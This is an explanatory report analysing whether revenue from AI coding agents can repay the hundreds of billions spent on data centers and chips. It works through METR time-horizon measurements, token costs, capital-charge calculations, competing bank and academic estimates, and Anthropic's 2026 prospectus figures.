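# Will AI coding tools earn enough to justify current AI investment?

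## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write, run and test code over many steps with limited supervision. The best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Coding agents have become one of the largest sources of paid AI use. Over the same period, technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly chips, buildings and power equipment. This spending is called capital expenditure. Investors want to know whether income from coding can repay it, or at least a good part of it. The answer depends only partly on how well the agents program, because even an excellent tool can fail to make money for its maker.

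### The chain from capability to return

For coding to repay the investment, a series of conditions has to hold, and each depends on the one before it.

| Link | What to check | How a gain can disappear here |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which tasks a model completes, and how reliably | Test tasks are tidier than paid work |
| Paid use | Money from customers, not numbers of users | Use is free, discounted or experimental |
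| More output | Software that people release and use | Extra code waits for review or never ships |
| Value to the buyer | Added sales or lower costs, minus fees and checking time | Teams build faster what nobody needed |
| Revenue to the seller | How much of the buyer's gain the price captures | Rivals push the price down |
| Profit | Revenue minus computing, staff and other costs | Heavy users cost more to serve than they pay |
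| Return on capital | Profit set against all the money invested | Chips age before they earn back their price |

Companies buy AI coding tools because they expect a benefit. They often learn only later whether the tools raised output, and later still whether that output was worth having. Strong sales are therefore good evidence that buyers expect a benefit, but weaker evidence that they have received one.

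AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write by much more than the amount of software that reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code. Successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by a cumulative 180%. Releases, the versions of a program made available to users, rose by only 30%, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. Counting only commits would therefore overstate the tools' effect on releases sixfold. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but says that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much because it has many other bottlenecks.

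This kind of shortfall may be temporary, since firms need time to reorganise around a new tool. But gains that arrive after the chips have worn out do not help to pay for them. Each later section tests one link.

### What a coding agent does

Earlier AI coding tools left most of the work to the programmer. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a developer types. A chat assistant answers a question or drafts a function, and the developer copies the result into the program, runs it and reports any errors back. An agent carries out these steps itself. Given a plain-language description, it inspects the existing code, edits files, runs commands and tests, reads the errors and tries again, according to the history of these products in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) distinguishes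 agents from assistants inside a code editor by their autonomy, scope of work, planning and how they hand work over. An autonomous agent typically delivers a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others review before it joins the main code.

The market for coding agents is less than three years old. Devin, one of the earliest, appeared in March 2024, followed by Claude Code in February 2025 and Codex in April and May of that year. A product's name doesn't show whether a study tested an agent. GitHub's Copilot began as autocomplete and gained an agent mode only in February 2025, so a finding about Copilot from 2023 concerns a different kind of tool, though people often mistakenly quote such findings as evidence for or against agents.

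### How tokens turn into a bill

Model companies measure use in tokens, which are units of text roughly the length of a short word. They charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher price for those it writes (output), and usually quote both per million tokens.

Agents use far more tokens than chat does because the model rereads the accumulated instructions, files and error messages at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15. A chat question of 1,000 tokens with a 500-token answer costs about one cent. An agent fixing a bug might take 40 steps and read an average of 60,000 tokens at each, which makes 2.4 million tokens of input, or $7.20. Another 20,000 tokens of output add 30 cents. Sellers commonly discount text that the model has just read. If nine-tenths of the input costs a tenth of the normal price, the total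 falls to about $1.70, which is still about 160 times the cost of the chat question.

At that rate, a subscriber paying $20 a month uses up the fee in about twelve tasks. Flat fees suit autocomplete because each user costs about the same to serve, but a few heavy users of agents can cost many times what they pay. Sellers have responded with usage-based pricing, which charges for tokens consumed instead of a fixed fee per user. The newsletter article *AI Coding Tools* describes an industry-wide shift from unlimited plans to metered credits, including GitHub's move of every Copilot plan to usage-based billing on June 1, 2026.

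Metering protects the seller's margin, but the buyer also pays for failed attempts, so the price per token is a poor guide to what the work costs. A better measure is the cost per accepted task, which is all spending on model use and human checking divided by the number of tasks whose result is good enough to keep.

### Who pays whom

In most companies the employer pays for a developer's coding agent, though a developer may pay personally. The money goes to a tool maker such as Cursor, which buys access to models from a model company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The model company rents computing power from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that builds computing capacity at very large scale. The hyperscaler buys chips, mostly from Nvidia. Some firms have more than one of these roles. Anthropic sells Claude Code directly to developers and employers, and Google trains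 models, runs data centers and designs its own chips.

This structure makes it easy to count the same money more than once. Suppose an employer pays a tool maker $100. The tool maker pays $70 of that to a model company, which pays $40 to a hyperscaler, which pays $25 to a chip maker. The four sellers together report $235 of revenue, but only the employer's $100 came from a customer who wanted software, and only that money can repay anyone's investment. Growth in the chip maker's sales is evidence of what hyperscalers expect, but not evidence that they are right.

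Hyperscalers have also invested in model companies, which spend part of the cash on renting the hyperscalers' computers. Model companies also sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not they use it. The hyperscaler can cite such a contract as future revenue, but whether it gets paid depends on the model company finding enough paying customers by the time the bills fall due. Most of those customers have made no commitment of similar length.

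### How far capability has risen

The best-known measure of capability in this field is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task, although for some tasks METR has to rely on an estimate. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to task length. In its usual form the curve is

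P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 7 hours or less.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was just under an hour, based on the original paper's estimate of roughly 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts that by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, about twelve. METR's report of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of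 tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In a January update, METR (2026) had found a long-run doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At that older pace, the horizon would have grown from about one hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Long horizons are hard to estimate because there are few long tasks to test on. For Opus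 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its older task set was unreliable above 16 hours.

Each doubling of the time horizon also represents a different amount of progress. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The recent increase has been in the harder range, above 30 minutes.

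### What the time horizon leaves out

The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks that they complete. A 27-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can replace 27 hours of an employee's work. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and such people take longer than someone who knows the code. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

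Success half the time is also a modest standard for a paying customer, who has to find out which tasks the model got right. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A buyer who could tell these groups apart in advance would get much more from the model.

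Workplace evidence points to shorter horizons. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On that figure, the 50% horizon for such work would be a few hours, far below 27 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports a larger gap at 80% success. Its extrapolation from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times the central estimate for work inside OpenAI, so that estimate is about 12 minutes. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on a general capability index rather than taking it from a METR measurement, and some of the tasks employees delegate may be impossible for anyone. Even a much smaller gap would matter here, because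 customers pay for work that is more like OpenAI's internal tasks than like a test set.

AI models also show weak judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. However, METR rated recent models as borderline, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly inadequate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for employees.

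The horizon also does not account for prices. Two models with the same horizon can differ greatly in what they cost to run, and METR does not ask whether anyone would pay for the finished task. The rise from one hour to 27 shows that agents can attempt much larger pieces of work than they could in early 2025, but it does not settle any of the other steps between that ability and earning enough to justify the investment.

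### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about AI coding often go wrong because one side is addressing whether coding agents are useful and the other whether selling them is profitable. Productivity trials and the experience of developers and employers provide evidence about usefulness. But a very useful product can lose money on every sale if competition or a generous flat fee keeps the price below the cost of serving it.

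Earning enough to justify the whole AI investment is much harder for coding tools than making a profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that coding agents left their sellers $20 billion a year after all running costs. That is 2% a year on $1 trillion of data centers and chips, too little even to replace the equipment as it ages. But coding does not have to justify the whole investment alone, because the same equipment also runs chatbots, search and other services. A more sensible question is what share coding can cover, and how likely the other uses are to cover the rest.

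"Justify" is also ambiguous, because the investment can be judged by investors' returns or by its benefit to society. The price of the product largely determines how much the two differ. Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to the buyer and costs $10 to produce. At a price of $60, the seller keeps $50 and the buyer gains $40. If competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, forces the price down to $12, the seller keeps $2 and the buyer gains $88. The total gain is $90 in both cases. Cheap agents could therefore be very good for the economy but ruinous for the people who financed them. Similarly, the builders of fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s lost fortunes on cables that later carried cheap internet traffic. Some costs also fall on people outside the sale, such as households whose electricity bills rise when a data center opens nearby.

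## Working out how much revenue the investment needs

A company pays for its chips once and uses them for several years, so an analyst has to turn the purchase price into a yearly cost before comparing it with yearly sales. The analyst groups the spending by how long the assets last, works out the yearly payment that repays each group with a return, adds the payments together, and then allows for running costs.

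### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

The yearly payment is the capital charge, the sum that repays an asset over its useful life together with a return to investors. It works like the repayments on a mortgage. For an asset that costs K, lasts n years and has to earn a yearly return of r (the cost of capital), the annuity formula gives the charge A:

A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

We assume $1 trillion of spending, with 60% on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings that last fifteen, and a 10% cost of capital.

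- Chips: $600 billion × 0.2638 = $158 billion a year
- Buildings: $400 billion × 0.1315 = $53 billion a year
- Capital charge: $211 billion a year

The $211 billion a year covers the equipment but not electricity, repairs or staff. If 60% of revenue is left after running costs, the owner needs $211 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $351 billion of revenue a year. *The Trillion-Dollar Capex Bet* (Capex Watch, 2026) puts the combined revenue of Microsoft 365, Office, LinkedIn and Dynamics at $135.3 billion for the twelve months to March 2026, so the owner in the example needs about 2.6 times as much.

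The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | $351 billion |
| Chips last six years | $317 billion |
| Chips last three years | $490 billion |
| Cost of capital is 7% | $317 billion |
| Cost of capital is 15% | $412 billion |
| 40% of revenue is left after running costs | $527 billion |

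Both costs of capital in the table are realistic. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two companies that sell access to the same Nvidia chips, one borrowing at 7% and the other at 15%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, pays 7% on most of its debt, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. At the higher rate, a company needs 30% more revenue from the same equipment.

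The formula also assumes that the chips bring in the same amount every year. If their earnings instead fall by 20% a year as better chips appear, the $600 billion of chips has to bring in $226 billion after running costs in the first year and $93 billion in the fifth, rather than $158 billion every year. Weak demand in the early years would therefore be costly, even if demand eventually arrived.

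The calculation so far covers a single round of spending. A company that spends $1 trillion every year is paying for five rounds of chips by the fifth year and needs about $1.76 trillion in annual revenue. Many published estimates disagree simply because some cover a year or two of purchases and others cover all the chips in use.

### What the companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their guidance for the full year totals $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will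 probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

The spending is already using up the companies' cash. The four had $62 billion of free cash flow over the latest twelve months, 70% less than a year before. In the Brookings Institution paper *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds Oracle to the group and puts capital expenditure at more than $400 billion in 2025 and more than $800 billion in 2026. The 2026 total would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

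Bank estimates are higher. According to 李 in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, Morgan Stanley's forecasts cover only data centers. According to 张 in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, Goldman Sachs expects six companies, the five above plus SpaceX, to spend $1.73 trillion on AI computing over 2026 and 2027.

| Figures from | What they count | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance | All capital spending, four companies | – | $720–740 billion | Higher, no figure |
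| Van Nieuwerburgh | All capital spending, five companies | Over $400 billion | Over $800 billion | – |
| Morgan Stanley | Data centers, four companies | $466 billion | $917 billion | $1,470 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | AI computing, six companies | – | $863 billion (two-year average) | $863 billion (two-year average) |

Morgan Stanley's figures cover only data centers, yet its 2026 figure is almost $190 billion above the midpoint of the same four companies' guidance for total capital expenditure. A bullish forecast can't fully explain the gap, because the bank's 2025 figure is also high. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts total capital expenditure by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion that year. The bank probably counts something that the other sources leave out, such as leased capacity, so its figures aren't directly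 comparable with the companies' guidance.

Total spending also includes more than AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of spending in the third quarter. Much of the rest went on the retail business, and the cloud division also runs ordinary websites and databases. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $581 billion for AI investment in the United States in 2026, compared with roughly $794 billion of capital expenditure by US hyperscalers. The two figures only partly overlap, because the first includes spending by other companies and the second includes spending on things other than AI.

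In the worked example, every $1,000 billion invested requires $351 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, investing $730 billion, the middle of the guidance for 2026, would require about $257 billion a year. If three-quarters of the spending were for AI, which is only an assumption, AI would have to bring in $192 billion of that. The example's 60% share for chips is slightly low. Google put 65% of its third-quarter technical spending into servers and networking, and Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a typical AI campus is 68%. Using 68% raises the revenue needed per $1,000 billion to $369 billion.

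Any such calculation goes out of date quickly. 赵 reports in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* that between the start of 2026 and September, analysts raised their forecasts of 2026–27 spending at the five listed companies from $1.14 trillion to $1.89 trillion.

### How long a chip earns money

Chip life is the most disputed assumption. Google says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. Amazon told investors that its servers break even after about three years and last five or six, while the buildings that house them last more than thirty.

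*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) argues for one to three years instead. It cites an unnamed Google architect who said that heavily used chips survive one or two years, and three at most. It also points to obsolescence, estimating that a token costs about five times as much to produce on a three-year-old Nvidia H100 as on the newer GB200.

One anonymous engineer's account is weak evidence against the companies' own experience of running these machines. The cost comparison is more serious, but it doesn't show that old chips become worthless after three years. Once a company has bought a chip, running it is worthwhile as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. Goldman Sachs puts those costs at about $0.84 billion a year per gigawatt of power a data center draws, and thinks each gigawatt has to earn $11.6 billion a year. Revenue could fall by 90% from that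 level and the old chips would still be worth running.

Owners who are short of space or power may replace old chips early, because new ones could produce far more from the same electrical connection. But the hyperscalers report that they are short of computing capacity, which keeps old equipment in use. Five years is a reasonable central assumption for a chip's useful life, and three is a reasonable stress test. Rental prices for older chips are a better guide for investors than failure rates, because a chip can run for six years but earn little after the third.

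### Why published estimates disagree

Estimates of the revenue that AI needs range from about $300 billion to $2 trillion a year. The gap comes more from what each estimate counts than from different views of AI.

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia set the pattern for this calculation. *Demand and the Revenue Gap* recounts how his estimate of the revenue needed grew from $200 billion to $600 billion. In the 2024 version, Cahn took Nvidia's yearly data-center sales of about $150 billion, doubled them to cover the rest of the data center, and doubled them again so that the businesses using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. This method was quick and easy to check, but it compared one year's purchases with one year's revenue. Cahn's 2026 figures, reported by interest.co.nz, correct this by counting revenue over the life of the equipment, so that about $750 billion of spending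 has to generate $1.5 trillion. Over five years that is $300 billion a year, not far from the $264 billion that the annuity formula gives.

Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) calculated that the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to support its data-center investment, and would fall $800 billion short. Bain expected that investment to exceed $500 billion a year by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*, so its test requires four dollars of sales for every dollar of yearly investment. Under the worked example's assumptions, five years of investment at $500 billion would need only about $880 billion a year, less than half as much. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* raises the shortfall to over $1.5 trillion by assuming a shorter life for the chips. Bain's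 investment forecast was far too low, as four companies will exceed its 2030 figure by more than $200 billion in 2026.

"Break even" can also mean different things. In September 2026 Goldman Sachs told clients that the largest US companies building AI infrastructure need about $300 billion of yearly AI revenue to break even, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). The bank's more detailed study from the same month shows how it could reach such a figure. It divides the $1.73 trillion for 2026 and 2027 into 70% computing equipment, written off over five years, and 30% land and buildings, written off over fifteen. The yearly sums are roughly:

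- Depreciation: $276 billion
- Pre-tax profit for a 15% return: $164 billion
- Electricity, staff and upkeep: $34 billion

Together these come to about $474 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion over 2028–30. If investors earned no return, the three-year total would fall to $908 billion, or $303 billion a year. The $300 billion in the note to clients is therefore probably the amount needed just to get the money back, and no investor would have put up the money for that.

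*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) includes the cost of capital in what companies must earn to break even. The two Stanford economists estimate that the same six companies have spent $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. The gap of nearly $1 trillion, which news reports have focused on, is the weakest number in the analysis. It compares the full price of equipment that has years of use left with the revenue from its first years, and it ignores running costs.

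Their estimate of future revenue is better. The companies would need $2.4 trillion over six years to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses. The lower figure averages $400 billion a year, close to the $422 billion the annuity formula gives for the same spending. To stay on course, the companies would need $520–850 billion next year, about three to four and a half times what they made this year.

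In the economists' original analysis, revenue triples or quadruples once and grows 13 to 45 times over six years, which is still extraordinary growth. Peck (2026), in the Axios article *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, instead says that revenue would have to triple or quadruple every year for a decade, but even tripling each year would multiply it by about 59,000. If spending continues as the economists forecast, reaching $5.7 trillion over 2026–30, the target becomes harder to meet, at between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion in revenue over ten years. Cummings told Axios that someone will eventually make trillions of dollars in profit, but not soon enough to justify the investments. The analysis also assumes that the cost of capital does not rise much, but Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, reports that Wall Street appears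 to be reaching its limit on lending for AI.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about whose revenue to count. Goldman puts running costs at only about 7% of revenue because it models a company that operates data centers. An AI model company that rents the computers also has to pay researchers, sales staff and everyone else. If it spends half its revenue on computing, $474 billion of rent requires $948 billion from final customers. Hyperscalers that sell AI services directly avoid this rental step, so the figure for the whole industry is between the two.

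Putting the estimates on the same scale narrows the range. The last column shows the yearly revenue needed for each $1,000 billion invested.

| Estimate | Spending | Return to investors | Revenue needed | Per $1,000 billion, each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $1,000 billion | 10% | $351 billion a year | $351 billion |
| Cahn, 2026 | $750 billion | None stated | $1,500 billion over five years (assumed life) | $400 billion |
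| Bernstein and Cummings | $1,200 billion | Cost of capital, or existing returns | $2,400–3,800 billion over six years | $333–528 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | $1,730 billion | 15% | $1,420 billion over three years | $274 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | $1,730 billion | 0% | $908 billion over three years | $175 billion |

Goldman Sachs is also more confident that the revenue will come. In mid-2026, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had $1.69 trillion of contracted work still to deliver. The bank calculates that the three companies need $1 trillion over 2028–30, or 59% of the contracted amount. These contracts are evidence of demand, but weaker evidence than they seem, because 赵 notes that a considerable share comes from a few AI laboratories whose ability to pay depends on raising more capital. Anthropic's compute commitments are among the contracts that need such scrutiny. The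 study also leaves out about $3 trillion of the companies' off-balance-sheet commitments. If chips lasted only three years, yearly depreciation would rise by another $161 billion.

Axios lists Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion alongside these estimates, but it is a forecast of US spending from 2025 to 2032, not of a shortfall. That spending averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than in the railroad and electrification booms. At the paper's cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, and with the worked example's asset lives, return and margin, each gigawatt needs about $15 billion of revenue a year. The 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032 would need about $2.8 trillion a year.

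### Common errors

A sound comparison sets the capital charges on all the equipment in use against revenue after running costs. The most common mistake is to compare one year's spending with the same year's revenue. Bernstein and Cummings's figures imply that the hyperscalers earned about $180 billion from AI this year, and subtracting that from $730 billion of capital expenditure suggests a shortfall of $550 billion. But the 2026 purchases need only about $257 billion a year, over several years, and some of the equipment is not yet in use. Comparing a single year's figures can also make the finances look better than they are, because it leaves out the chips bought in earlier years.

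The revenue count should also include what AI adds to products that aren't sold as AI. Google and Meta use the same kinds of chips to rank search results and choose advertisements, and any gain appears in their ordinary sales. Longterm Wiki's *AI Revenue Sources* puts Meta's AI advertising tools at a run-rate of more than $60 billion. Leaving out these gains makes the investment look worse than it is, but counting the full $60 billion would overstate them, since most of those advertisers would have bought advertisements anyway. If AI raised the sales a tenth above what they would otherwise have been, its contribution would be about $5.5 billion.

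*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found that figures for the 2025 "AI market" vary with the definition, from $37 billion for generative AI bought by US businesses to $1,478 billion for all AI spending worldwide, including hardware. Using the larger figure to show that AI can repay the cost of its hardware would count that cost as income.

It is fairer to expect coding to cover a share of the cost in proportion to the computing it uses than to treat the whole investment as a bet on coding, as some people do. If coding agents used 20% of the capacity in the worked example, they would have to bring in 20% of the $351 billion, or about $70 billion a year for every $1,000 billion invested. The share is hard to estimate because companies rarely publish how they divide their computers between uses, and training one model serves coding, chat and search at once.

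## Counting what customers pay for coding agents

There is no official statistic for worldwide spending on coding agents, so an analyst has to add it up product by product. Most sellers publish one revenue figure for everything they sell, and some publish only a number of users. Revenue figures can also be either recognized or run-rate. Recognized revenue is what a company has earned over a period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, so it assumes a pace the company has not yet sustained for twelve months.

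Anthropic is the natural starting point because it sells one of the best-known coding agents and has recently had to open its books.

### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Its shares began trading on November 19, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). That implies an offer price of about $83, above the range of $70 to $78 in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) two days earlier. The listing forced Anthropic to publish accounts, though investors' enthusiasm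 isn't evidence of what customers pay.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it reached $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure for the same months of 2025 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Anthropic added unaudited third-quarter accounts in an amendment on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16,956 million for that quarter and $11,555 million for the second, which leaves about $4,731 million for the first. Adding roughly $2.0 billion from the last quarter of 2025 brings recognized revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 to about $35 billion.

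Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives more weight to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals', and also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer.

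A few customers provide a large share of Anthropic's revenue. In the twelve months to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year before. More than 1,900 of them passed $1 million, and about 250 passed $10 million. If each had spent only the minimum for its group, the total would be $5.2 billion, or 15% of Anthropic's revenue for the period. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. The number of customers above $100,000 is therefore a good sign of how widely businesses have adopted Claude, but it shows little about which customers provide most of the revenue.

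Existing customers have also increased their spending very quickly. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times what they spent then. The measure excludes individual subscribers. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. Outside estimates of a private company's finances can be that far off, which also matters for the coding share discussed below.

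Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue, about $7.8 billion, came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The share was about 11% in 2023, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese technology publication's article on the notes to the accounts. Anthropic records fees to such partners as a marketing expense, so its revenue probably includes the marketplaces' cut.

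Anthropic also discloses that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, in which someone queries a model a huge number of times to train another model on the answers. These payments are weak evidence of what developers will pay for coding, and they will stop if Anthropic enforces its rules.

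### Run rate against revenue

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion annualizes to about $46 billion. By August, reports put the company's run rate above $65 billion, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also uses $65 billion. The two numbers differ by nearly $20 billion because they describe different dates. The middle of the second quarter is mid-May, about three months before the August figure, and growth of 12% a month would account for the difference.

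Later accounts support the August figure. Third-quarter revenue, whose midpoint is mid-August, annualizes to $68 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives a run rate of more than $47 billion in late May, very close to the surrounding quarter's annualized revenue of $46 billion. So Anthropic's run rates have fairly described its current sales, but it is a mistake to treat them as a year's income.

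| Run rate | Recognized revenue over the preceding year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, December 2024 | $0.39 billion | 2.6 |
| $9 billion, end of 2025 | $4.6 billion | 2.0 |
| $81 billion, October 31, 2026 | About $35 billion, to September 30 | 2.3 |

Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, explains how the company gets the latest figure. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If the mix was still that of the first half, when usage brought in 80% of revenue, $81 billion corresponds to:

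- Usage: about $5.0 billion in 28 days × 13 = $65 billion
- Subscriptions: about $1.35 billion a month × 12 = $16 billion

Multiplying by 13 makes the figure sensitive to anything unusual in those four weeks. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a single month, according to *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The story is second-hand, but as an illustration, a one-off payment of that size in those four weeks would add $6.5 billion to the run rate and only $500 million to the year's revenue.

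October's jump calls for some caution for the same reason. Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion that month, but part of the increase may come from customers returning after a slow summer. Anthropic warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, and that the figure can include fees from customers it later finds were breaking its rules.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue is coding

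Anthropic splits revenue by how customers pay in the notes to its accounts. In the first half of 2026, usage-based payments brought in $13.1 billion and subscriptions $3.2 billion. 极客公园's detailed reading of the filing doesn't mention coding's share of revenue, and it can't be calculated from this split because developers pay for Claude Code in both ways and other customers also pay by usage.

Spending by different types of user is the most useful clue. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't code average under $75 a month. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan spend about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month. 极客公园 misreads this comparison in its summary, applying the factor of 20 to everyone with Claude Code.

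If the other 95% of Claude Code users spend $150 a month, a figure invented for illustration, the average Claude Code user spends about $218. Claude Code users then account for about 74% of spending on the Enterprise plan if they make up half of its users, and 42% if they make up a fifth. Some of their spending also pays for work other than coding. The disclosure is convincing evidence that coding users spend more, but calculating their share of spending requires the number of users in each group.

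Older figures for Claude Code alone suggest a smaller share. Inter Capital puts its annualized revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, and Morningstar also gives more than $2.5 billion for February. Those amounts are about 11% of Anthropic's $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 and 18% of its $14 billion run rate in February.

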